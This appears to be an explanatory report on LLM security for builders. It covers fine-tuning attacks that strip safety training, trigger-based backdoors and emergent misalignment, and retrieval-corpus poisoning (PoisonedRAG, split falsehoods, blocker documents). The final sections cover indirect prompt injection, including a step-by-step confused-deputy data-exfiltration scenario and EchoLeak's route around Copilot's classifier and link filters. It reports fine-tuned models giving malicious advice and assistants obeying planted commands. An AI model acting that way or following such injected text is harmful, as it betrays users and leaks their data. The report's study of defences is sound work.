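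In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the change spread widely only when the model initially refused many of the training questions and no superficial cue set those questions apart. The model initially refused 94% of the questions in one harmless dataset and 91% in another. It answered 5% of 520 harmful requests without refusing after training on the first dataset, which had a superficial cue, and 69% after training on the second, which had none. Each figure comes from a single run, and the measure counts any answer without a refusal phrase, even a useless one, but the gap is very large for two datasets with such similar initial refusal rates.

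Models refuse few questions about headphones, so fine-tuning on the company's tickets should weaken the model's safety training less than fine-tuning on, say, a security firm's tickets would. This is a guess based on the mechanism, and nobody seems to have tested it on support tickets.

### Why a refusal is easy to lose

One proposed reason for this fragility is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model assigns a probability to a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, or equivalently by adding their logarithms:

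log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" usually continues as help. Safety training can therefore work mainly by making a refusal the most likely opening, without changing much of what the model would write after a different opening. To undo this, fine-tuning only has to shift the probabilities of the first few tokens back.

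The speed of the attacks fits this account. Qi and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 used ten examples and took only five updates to the model's parameters. They concluded that safety training makes relatively surface-level changes. Qi later developed the first-tokens explanation with other colleagues.

Safety training probably affects more than the opening of a reply. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the probabilities that three versions of a Qwen model gave to an unethical reply. The safety-trained version gave lower and lower probabilities as the reply grew more unethical, so in that example the effect of safety training extended past the opening. *Safety Offset Learning*, by Kazdan and colleagues, reports a fine-tuning attack that bypasses defences limited to the first tokens.

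### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect they named emergent misalignment. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open Qwen coding model on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not warn the user. The models' responses included praise for Hitler, calls for AI to enslave humans, and dangerous suggestions for a bored user.

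The comparison datasets matter as much as the main result, because they rule out some simple explanations.

| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code, no warning | GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time |
| 500 different examples of insecure code | Little misalignment |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | No misalignment |
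| The same insecure code, requested for teaching purposes | No misalignment in the original tests |
| Insecure code only when a trigger was present | Normal without the trigger, strongly misaligned with it |

The teaching dataset contained exactly the same answers as the insecure one, so flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. The effect of training also depended on whether the user had asked for the flaw. A separate comparison showed that emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. The insecure-code model refused malicious requests much more often than a jailbroken model, one that complies with harmful requests, yet gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

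The 20% figure comes from a small set of questions, and the original suite had only eight. But other researchers have found the effect under many conditions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did. A model trained on bad advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than absurd advice, and it is harder for a company to catch by skimming its examples.

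A few careless tickets in the fine-tuning data would probably not be enough to cause misalignment. When OpenAI researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment became visible when 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice and 75% for code.

### A bad character, lost restraint or ordinary generalisation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain the effect as a change in the character the model imitates. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, including villains and people giving sarcastic bad advice, and a model learns to imitate them all. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers, the easiest adjustment may be for the model to imitate more strongly a character who would give them, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

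To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler components, many of which people can interpret. One of these components, or features, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the behaviour.

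Giordani argues instead that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, so the pretrained model's behavior returns. In his comparison, the insecure-code model and the pretrained model assigned similar probabilities to a harmful reply, while the safety-trained model assigned it a much lower one. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reaches much the same conclusion about GPT-4o.

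The OpenAI experiments pose a problem for this view. The researchers repeated them on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of refusals can't explain its misalignment. However, this version had still been trained to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning may have eroded some of that training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found signs of both processes in four other models. Features for sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

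Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a wholesale change of character. They took the model before fine-tuning and measured how far its activations on a test question lay from its average activations on the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the closer a question was to the training data, the more malicious the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3.1 models. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of questions and reported the best layer of each model. They also found that activations from before fine-tuning could be used to predict which questions would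 get misaligned answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues also rewrote datasets without changing their content. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average when the examples looked like programming tasks than when they looked like requests for advice. A model instructed through its system prompt to be evil showed no link between distance and malice, and they take this as evidence against the character explanation. It counts against a character that is always present but doesn't rule out one that appears mainly in situations resembling the training data, which would fit most of the results on both sides.

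### Repairs that hide the problem

Early work suggested that a little training on harmless data could fix emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very quick recovery, but traced much of it to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign their models repeatedly.

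Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that some repairs stop the bad behaviour only on ordinary tests. They mixed insecure code with good conversations and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result. Even with 90% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When a system prompt requested answers to the same questions in a code format, just 20% insecure code was enough to produce rates of 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

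The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned the trigger from the difference between the good and bad examples, though nobody had planted one on purpose.

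After further training on 10,000 good conversations, a model could also pass the standard tests but still misbehave on prompts that resembled code. Models trained on a dataset of insecure code for teaching had passed the original tests, but GPT-4.1 models trained on the same dataset gave misaligned answers when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

The researchers also examined inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn it as its default. This too worked on standard tests, but instructions similar to the one used in training could bring the behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs or including written reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

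### What a provider can check

A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers can intervene before, during and after training. Before training, it can screen the uploaded examples. Microsoft does this automatically, and the fine-tuning job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity.

Screening tools vary widely in how much harmful data they catch. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's moderation tool, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, whereas GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples. Customers who try to evade screening can often do so. Screening also does little to stop customers from weakening a model's safety training by accident. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples that weaken safety are usually harder to stop than harmful ones, because they contain nothing for toxicity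 detectors to find.

During training, the provider can mix in its own examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Customer's data | Harmfulness rate without refusals | Refusals added | Rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 100 | 23.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 87.3% | 10 | 13.0% |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 250 | 21.8% |
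| Alpaca | 31.8% | 1,000 | 22.1% |

Mixing in refusals helped in every case, but no model became as safe as it had been before fine-tuning. For Alpaca, quadrupling the number of refusals brought no further improvement.

The provider can also restrict how far training moves the model. A simple way is to add a penalty for distance from the original parameters:

L = L_task + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L_task is the ordinary training loss, θ₀ the original parameters, θ the new ones and λ the weight of the penalty. A higher λ preserves more of the safety training but makes it harder for the model to learn the customer's task. More elaborate methods restrict only the changes that seem to affect safety. In their survey, Li, Liu and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, and that results depended on the model.

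Finally, the provider can test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. OpenAI checks 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. This is the most useful check for accidental damage because it detects failures regardless of their cause. It can also inconvenience honest customers. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a model for planning data analysis had failed the safety tests, although an earlier model trained on the same data had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this.

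Safety testing is poor at detecting behaviour that depends on a trigger. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 refusals that did not. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on test prompts without the trigger, close to the original 1.8%, but 63.3% when they added the trigger. A provider can catch some of what its tests miss by filtering requests and answers while the model is in use.

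### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

All of these checks work only when training happens on the provider's machines. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can fine-tune it on their own hardware, where the provider cannot run the checks or stop the training.

| Stage | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The provider can screen the data | Only the person training the model has to see the data |
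| During training | The provider sets the method and can add refusals | The person training chooses everything |
| Before release | The provider can test and block the model | Testing is voluntary |
| In use | The provider can filter answers and close accounts | Whoever runs the model decides whether to filter |
| After misuse comes to light | The provider can withdraw the model | Copies stay in circulation |

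Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI policy and research, argued that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risk much closer to that of an open one. That was a fair reading of the evidence then, since OpenAI's safeguards had not stopped Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs. Tests that can block a fine-tuned model have since widened the gap in risk, and the coming end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning will widen it further, at least for OpenAI's models. An attacker who only wants a capable model without refusals can download one instead.

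With open weights, an honest builder like the headphone company could inspect the model's activations, add its own refusals and restrict the updates. A hosted service usually offers few of these options. *Surgery*, a 2026 paper on defending hosted fine-tuning, assigns all responsibility for safety to the provider. That goes too far, because the provider can't know what a particular product should and shouldn't do.

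### What the builder can do

OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations. None of OpenAI's 13 categories is specifically about honesty, so a support assistant that misled customers about refunds might pass all of them. The headphone company asks the model questions before and after fine-tuning to catch poisoned tickets, and these would cover refunds. The company should add harmful requests to these questions and ask them all with the system prompt that the assistant will use with customers.

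Given the results on conditional misalignment, some of those questions should look like the training data. If the tickets begin with an order number and a product name, some test questions should too. The company could also ask about the products that had the worst replies in the old tickets, since those products may have become cues for bad advice.

If refusals fall, the company can lower the learning rate, add examples of proper refusals and retrain from the original model. It can also pass the assistant's answers through a filter, such as the free moderation service described in OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, though this won't detect a politely worded false claim about a warranty. Or it can rely on the system prompt and the help pages instead of fine-tuning, since neither changes the parameters that hold the provider's safety training.

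## False documents in a retrieval corpus

A company that relies on its help pages instead of fine-tuning depends on what its search returns. The headphone company's assistant has no other source for details such as the returns policy, so it tends to repeat what the retrieved passages state. Anyone who can add a document with a false statement to the collection may be able to change an answer without modifying the model. The document doesn't need to contain commands to the model, which are a separate danger.

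### Two conditions for a false passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, described the attack that most later work builds on. For a question Q, the search selects the k passages in the corpus D that are most similar to it. Call this set E(Q; D). The attacker picks M questions, chooses a wrong answer Rᵢ for each question Qᵢ, and adds N passages per question. If Γ stands for all the added passages, the attacker wants to maximise

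(1/M) Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a false passage P has to meet:

- **Retrieval:** P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ). The passage must be among the k that the search selects.
- **Generation:** LLM(Q, {P}) = R. The model must give the wrong answer when P is the only passage it reads.

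These conditions can conflict. A passage that repeats the question is very similar to it but doesn't answer it, while a convincing false statement may score too low for the search to select it. The researchers therefore joined two pieces of text, one for each condition. They had a language model write a false statement of about 30 words, then put text resembling the question in front of it. In the basic version, the attacker can't read the corpus or send queries to the target system's search or language model.

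The test of the attack used three public collections, with 100 questions for each. For each question, the attacker added five passages to the collection, the system retrieved five, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answer. The table shows the success rate of the full attack and of each part alone.

| Collection | Passages in the corpus | Question-like text only | False statement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
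| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 3% | 69% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 6% | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 2% | 57% | 91% |

On HotpotQA, the false statement was similar enough to the question to be retrieved without any added text. On the other two collections, the search missed more than half of the false statements when nothing was added to them.

The size of the corpus gave little protection. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, because a false passage competes only with the passages closest to the question. When the researchers asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the planted passages were retrieved for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers, so a company that tested its assistant on a random sample of questions would probably not notice the attack.

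The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew the exact wording of the questions, which had short factual answers. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, success fell to 87%, 93% and 79%. The scoring also counted any response containing the attacker's answer as a success, including a few that placed it in an "alternate universe". People who checked GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions put the success rate at 92%, compared with 97% under this scoring.

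### Five passages about opened earbuds

Suppose the headphone company indexes its customer forum along with its help pages, and a customer asks whether she can return opened earbuds. The company accepts them within 30 days. Before the attack, the five passages most similar to her question all contain this policy, with similarity scores of 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66.

A rival seller then writes three forum posts claiming that the company never takes back opened earbuds. The posts use the words customers use, and they score 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80. The assistant now receives these passages:

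| Passage | Similarity | Can she return them? |
|---|---|---|
| False forum post | 0.88 | No |
| False forum post | 0.85 | No |
| Returns policy | 0.82 | Yes |
| False forum post | 0.80 | No |
| Help page on exchanges | 0.79 | Yes |

Three honest passages no longer reach the assistant, even though the rival deleted nothing. Zou and colleagues tested how much the mix matters by varying the number of false passages among the five retrieved for each question in the Natural Questions dataset.

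| False passages out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

If the same rates applied to the headphone company, the rival would succeed 84% of the time. One false passage among four clean ones still worked in nearly half of the cases, so the model was not choosing answers by the number of passages that supported them. One likely reason is that many of the clean passages were about the right subject but didn't contain the answer, so few of them directly contradicted the false one.

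### One passage, many questions or no answer at all

An attacker often needs to plant only one document per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one planted text per question, and reports better results than earlier attacks. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that one passage was usually enough for the PoisonedRAG attack too. When they planted five passages per question on Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in 92 of 100 responses. In 91 of those 92 cases, at least one of the planted passages could produce the wrong answer alone. The extra passages help mainly by pushing legitimate ones out of the top five.

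Other attacks cover a whole topic, so the attacker doesn't have to predict each question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several. UniC-RAG groups many questions and generates a small set of texts for each group. MIRAGE generates different types of user and predicts what they would ask. Topic-FlipRAG shifts the opinion that a system expresses on a subject, without knowing the questions in advance. A rival could use such methods to target everything customers ask about battery life.

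Of the 64 attacks in the survey, 31 target future questions or unknown records in this way, though that number includes attacks that extract private data. Only two of the 56 defences cover such cases, and both protect private data. So none of the defences in the survey was built mainly to stop someone from slanting answers across a topic.

Some attackers only want to stop the system from answering. In *Machine Against the RAG*, a 2025 paper, Avital Shafran, Roei Schuster and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a single "blocker" document can make a system decline to answer a question, apparently because it lacks the information or because answering would be unsafe. This is an attack on availability, and the company could easily mistake the result for a gap in its help pages. If a defence withholds answers when it detects signs of poisoning, an attacker can block an answer just by triggering that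 defence.

### A falsehood split across two passages

Many defences look for a passage that states the wrong answer. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids such a passage by splitting the falsehood between two. Suppose one forum post says that a company's cheapest earbuds have the same seals as its swimming earbuds, and another says that any earbuds with those seals survive an hour underwater. Neither post says that the cheapest earbuds are waterproof, but a model that reads both may conclude that they are. Neither passage meets the generation condition alone, so that condition is less necessary than Zou and colleagues thought.

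Zhang and colleagues planted two passages for each question, and the system retrieved ten. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the answering model, their attack succeeded 83% to 90% of the time across the same three collections. PoisonedRAG, also limited to two planted passages, with ten retrieved, succeeded 32% to 76% of the time.

Much of the difference came from wording added to the end of each passage to make it look more authoritative. Without these endings, the success rate was 42% on Natural Questions, 66% on HotpotQA and 40% on MS-MARCO. The researchers adjusted the endings based on the system's answers, using up to 25 queries per question. On a live system, an attacker would presumably have to edit the planted passages between queries, which a forum's moderators might notice.

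Zhang and colleagues argue that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable to this attack. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 46% with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Dahal and Xiong's results suggest the opposite. They planted one passage meant to mislead only in combination with a genuine passage. The combination caused Llama 3 8B to answer seven of 311 questions incorrectly, but caused no errors in the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

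The two designs differ enough to explain the disagreement. Dahal and Xiong planted only half of the false argument and added no endings to strengthen it. A capable model can follow a longer chain of reasoning, but it may also be better at noticing when the chain contradicts another passage. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, so they can't settle which ability matters more.

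### Filtering out suspicious passages

The simplest defences try to remove false passages before the model reads them. Zou and colleagues tried deleting exact duplicates, but this had no effect because a language model had worded each false passage differently. They also looked for improbable text, but fluent false passages scored much like genuine ones. Retrieving more passages, so that false ones made up a smaller share, helped somewhat. But with five false passages among 50, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA, and the model had ten times as much text to read.

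Newer filters look for subtler signs. AVFilter checks whether the model's attention to one passage is unusually high, and FilterRAG looks for an unnatural density of keywords. RAGForensics uses a language model to trace a wrong answer back to the passages responsible, and RAGDefender groups passages to separate the likely poisoned ones from the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested these filters, along with ReliabilityRAG, on Natural Questions with two planted passages out of ten.

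| Defence | PoisonedRAG's success rate | InceptionRAG's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 88.0% |
| AVFilter | 16.7% | 72.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 20.1% | 56.5% |
| RAGForensics | 9.2% | 48.0% |
| FilterRAG | 3.4% | 40.6% |
| RAGDefender | 1.0% | 28.9% |

Every filter made both attacks less successful, and RAGDefender nearly eliminated the older one. But the split attack still succeeded more than a quarter of the time against the best filter in the table. The results also varied by collection. FilterRAG was the best defence against InceptionRAG on HotpotQA, where it cut the success rate from 90.3% to 15.3%, but on MS-MARCO the attack still succeeded 57.0% of the time.

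### Comparing passages with one another

ReliabilityRAG checks passages for contradictions and answers from the largest set in which no two passages contradict each other. It can also favour passages that rank higher in the search. In the earbuds example, it would discard a single false post that contradicted four honest passages. But three false posts that agreed with one another would form the largest set, and it would discard the honest passages instead. Favouring higher-ranked passages wouldn't help, because two of the false posts rank first and second.

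Split falsehoods are hard for this method to catch because the two halves need not contradict anything. ReliabilityRAG lowered InceptionRAG's success rate on HotpotQA from 90.3% to only 78.6%.

TrustRAG groups passages to find suspicious ones, then has the model compare the rest with what it learned in training and resolve any conflicts. This could work well for a question about the highest mountain, which every large model can answer without retrieval. It's less promising for a question about the headphone company's returns policy. The company uses retrieval because the model wasn't trained on that policy, so the model has little to compare the passages with.

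### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG that works without identifying which passages are false. The model answers the question several times, each time from a different passage or small group of passages, so a false passage can corrupt only one of the answers. Software then combines the answers.

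The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose the system retrieves five passages and b of them are false, which leaves 5 − b clean ones. Among the clean passages, let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker does best by giving all b false votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win only if

v₁ > v₂ + b, or equivalently v₁ − v₂ > b

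The clean passages have only 5 − b votes, so the lead can't exceed 5 − b. A guarantee therefore requires 5 − b > b, or b < 2.5.

| False passages | Clean passages | Lead needed among clean votes | Is a guarantee possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Yes, even if one clean passage gives the runner-up answer (3 to 1) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Only if all three clean passages agree |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | No, because the largest possible lead is 2 |

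If the rival plants one post about earbuds, the correct answer wins the vote four to one, whereas a model that read all five passages together might have given the false answer nearly half the time. If the rival plants three posts, the false answer wins three to two every time, but a model that read the passages together might still have answered correctly in 16% of cases. With voting, the model cannot take into account that the returns policy is more authoritative than a forum post.

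The calculation also assumes that the clean passages contain the answer. Web search often returns several pages with the same fact, but a well-organised help centre avoids repetition and may state its returns policy on just one page. The model would then reply that it doesn't know when given any of the other clean passages, so a single malicious passage would be enough to tie the vote. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help unless useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones.

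Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free text is harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer. RobustRAG has two ways around this:

- The software can extract keywords from each separate answer and count each keyword once per answer. It keeps those that appear often enough, and the model writes a final answer from them without seeing the passages. Replies of "I don't know" don't count, so a blocker document that causes such a reply loses only its own vote.
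- The software can instead add up the probabilities that the separate runs assign to each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so a false passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

Because each passage's influence has a limit, the researchers could calculate the minimum share of questions the system would get right, whatever the attacker wrote. With one malicious passage among ten, this minimum, called certified accuracy, was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on questions with short free-text answers. Against PoisonedRAG's passages, the same short-answer systems gave the attacker's answer 3% to 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 80% without the defence. Accuracy on clean passages fell by at most seven percentage points on the question-answering tests, and responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The main models tested were small ones from 2023,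 with 7 billion parameters.

Isolation should also stop a split falsehood, because the two halves never reach the model together. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar defence, HODOR, which consistently reduced InceptionRAG's success but made the system noticeably worse at legitimate questions that require facts from several passages. For example, answering a customer who asks whether she can return opened earbuds bought in a sale may require both the returns policy and the sale terms. Putting several passages in each group helps with such questions, but leaves fewer groups for the vote.

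### What a lower success rate can hide

Researchers usually judge these defences by how many attacks they stop. Dahal and Xiong point out that a defence can also cause wrong answers. They collected four answers to each question, from clean and poisoned passages, with and without the defence. If P is the share of questions where the defence removes the attacker's answer and J is the share where it introduces that answer, the net benefit is

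N = P − J

Researchers tested an adapted version of TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted passage per question. Without the defence, 60 responses contained the attacker's answer. The defence removed that answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the total did not change. Counting only the removals would have made the defence appear to stop a third of the successful attacks.

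That result depended on searching each response for the attacker's words. Dahal and Xiong also had GPT-4o mini judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer or only mentioned it. By that measure, the defence appeared to work well, with wrong answers falling from 35 to 11. The researchers then checked all 40 changed responses by hand. The defence had appeared to prevent a wrong answer in 20 of them, and had actually done so in 16. It had appeared to introduce a wrong answer in the other 20, but had done so in only six. In the remaining 14, the defended system had mentioned the false claim to question it.

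The choice of measure could reverse the ranking of two defences. On Natural Questions, word matching found the attacker's answer in 46 responses with TrustRAG and 42 with an adapted version of RobustRAG. The judge found 7 endorsements of that answer with TrustRAG and 20 with RobustRAG.

The judge's verdict is more useful, but it leaves doubts about TrustRAG. On 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions with no poisoning, the judge reached no verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct, compared with 80 answers without a defence. TrustRAG may have avoided some false answers by giving vague ones, which would be a poor trade-off for a support assistant. The original versions of both defences might also perform differently, because Dahal and Xiong adapted them to a common test.

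Simply instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased its endorsements of the attacker's answer, from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Builders therefore can't assume that a warning in the system prompt will do no harm.

They also tested detectors that block an answer if the similarity scores of the retrieved passages look abnormal. With one false passage per question on HotpotQA, two such detectors each caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer, at a setting meant to give false alarms on 1% of clean questions. With five false passages, neither caught any of the 96 such responses. A single planted passage probably stands out because it scores much higher than the other retrieved passages, whereas five planted passages all score about the same. On Natural Questions, the detectors caught only about half of the successful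 attacks even with one false passage.

Score detectors, contradiction checks and votes work best when only a minority of the retrieved passages are false. An attacker who can plant one forum post can usually plant five, so the company needs a way to limit how many enter the corpus.

### Protecting the corpus itself

Few researchers have worked on protecting the corpus itself. Xu and colleagues sorted 135 studies published up to April 2026 by the point at which each attack or defence acts. They counted 42 attacks that begin by poisoning the corpus and only four defences that protect it. Two of the four record where documents come from, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the documents that caused it. The remaining defences act later, during or after retrieval, or protect private data.

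The count reflects where researchers have put their effort, but it doesn't measure how well real systems are protected. Xu and colleagues chose 132 of the 135 studies from 552 eligible ones, and a new attack is easier to publish than a sensible editing policy. A survey of research papers also wouldn't include the ordinary controls companies already have over who can change a document.

The headphone company could leave the forum out of the index, but it would lose useful answers from other customers. It could instead search the official pages first and turn to the forum only when they contain nothing relevant. For refunds, warranties and safety, it could use only the official pages and require a second employee to approve changes to those pages. These rules would have stopped all three of the rival's posts, even if nobody had recognised them as false.

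### The Pravda network

A company can decide who edits its help pages, but a chatbot that searches the web draws on pages that anyone can publish. The Pravda network, a Russian operation that mass-produces articles, is a difficult case because its text could reach a chatbot through either training or live search.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about 33% of the time. NewsGuard tested 15 claims with three kinds of prompt: neutral questions, leading questions and requests from someone trying to spread the claim. Seven of the chatbots linked to Pravda articles.

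In the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025, however, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reported little evidence that the Pravda network had manipulated the four chatbots they tested. Of the 416 responses they collected, only 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to warn that the claims were disputed. They attributed most of the references to data voids, subjects on which reputable outlets have published little.

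The two rates aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network was spreading and designed a third of its prompts to elicit false content, so its 33% doesn't reflect what ordinary users see. The later study was small, and different questions could have changed its rates too. Both studies date from 2025, and the chatbots have changed since.

Neither study cleanly separates the effects of training from those of search. A link to a Pravda article is good evidence that the chatbot found the article through search, but a false claim without a link could come from either. Researchers could help distinguish the two by asking the same questions with search switched off, or by asking about claims the network first published after the model's training ended. The links and the data voids make live search the better-supported explanation for the documented cases, but they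 don't rule out an effect through training.

False documents in training data and in search results need different remedies. Filtering a training corpus, as TildeOpen's developers did, wouldn't stop a chatbot from finding a Pravda article through search. A search provider can exclude the network's sites immediately, but that doesn't affect text a model has already learned.

Data voids also weaken the defences that compare passages. If nobody else has written about a claim, the network can fill all five places in the search results. It publishes through roughly 150 sites, so five copies of one story can look like five independent sources. Giving each publisher one vote would be better than giving each passage one, but only if the provider knows which sites share a publisher.

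## Retrieved documents that give the model instructions

A false forum post about opened earbuds changes what the assistant tells a customer, but the assistant is still answering her question. A post can also contain a command, such as an order to email her details to a stranger. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and a model that follows the command carries out the attacker's task instead of the customer's. The potential harm depends mostly on what actions the assistant can take besides answering.

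### False evidence and embedded commands

A command in a document can work whatever the user asks, as long as the search selects the passage containing it, while false evidence affects only the questions it bears on. Comparing passages may expose a false claim, but it is less likely to expose a command, because a command usually doesn't contradict the other passages.

Some sentences can be read as either evidence or instructions. Suppose a page says "Always refer refund requests to this address", followed by an email address. If a customer asks where to send her request, the assistant can use the sentence as evidence, though it may be false. If the assistant can send email, it may instead follow the sentence as an instruction and forward every refund request, with names and order numbers, to whoever owns the address. Help pages are full of such sentences, and the headphone company wants its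 assistant to act on most of them. The wording alone doesn't show whether this one is legitimate, because the head of support could have put it on an official page or a stranger could have put it in a forum post as an attack.

### From a stranger's ticket to an employee's permissions

Suppose the company's staff use a version of the assistant that can read tickets, look up orders and send email. An attack could then go like this:

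1. An outsider opens a ticket that contains an ordinary complaint and a command.
2. The company's software indexes the ticket.
3. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the open refund cases, and the search returns the ticket.
4. The model treats the command as part of its task and asks its tools to email a list of recent orders to an outside address.
5. The tools check whether the employee may look up orders and send email. She may, so they do it.

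The outsider did not need a password, because the tools checked the employee's permissions even though the outsider had requested the action. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority this way a "confused deputy".

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built test applications on GPT-4 with access to search, email, an address book and a simple memory, and they also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat through invisible text on a web page. In one test, Bing Chat got a researcher who was playing a journalist to reveal a name, then urged him to follow a link. In another, the email application read a message containing an injection and forwarded the injection to people in the address book, as a computer worm would. Bing Chat ended conversations when users typed known jailbreak prompts,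 but it did not block similar text that came from a web page.

These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would work. The researchers had prepared all the content that the test applications could read. Injections hidden in code that GitHub Copilot used to suggest more code were much less effective inside larger programs.

### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Labs found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how a single email could have leaked confidential material from anything Copilot could read on the victim's behalf. The victim would have triggered the leak, without clicking on anything, by later asking Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email along with internal documents.

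The attack got around several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier looked for injected commands, but the email was worded as an ordinary business request to a person. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed links written in one particular format. The chat window loaded images automatically, so an image's address could carry stolen text to the attacker's server. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, but the attack used an approved Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

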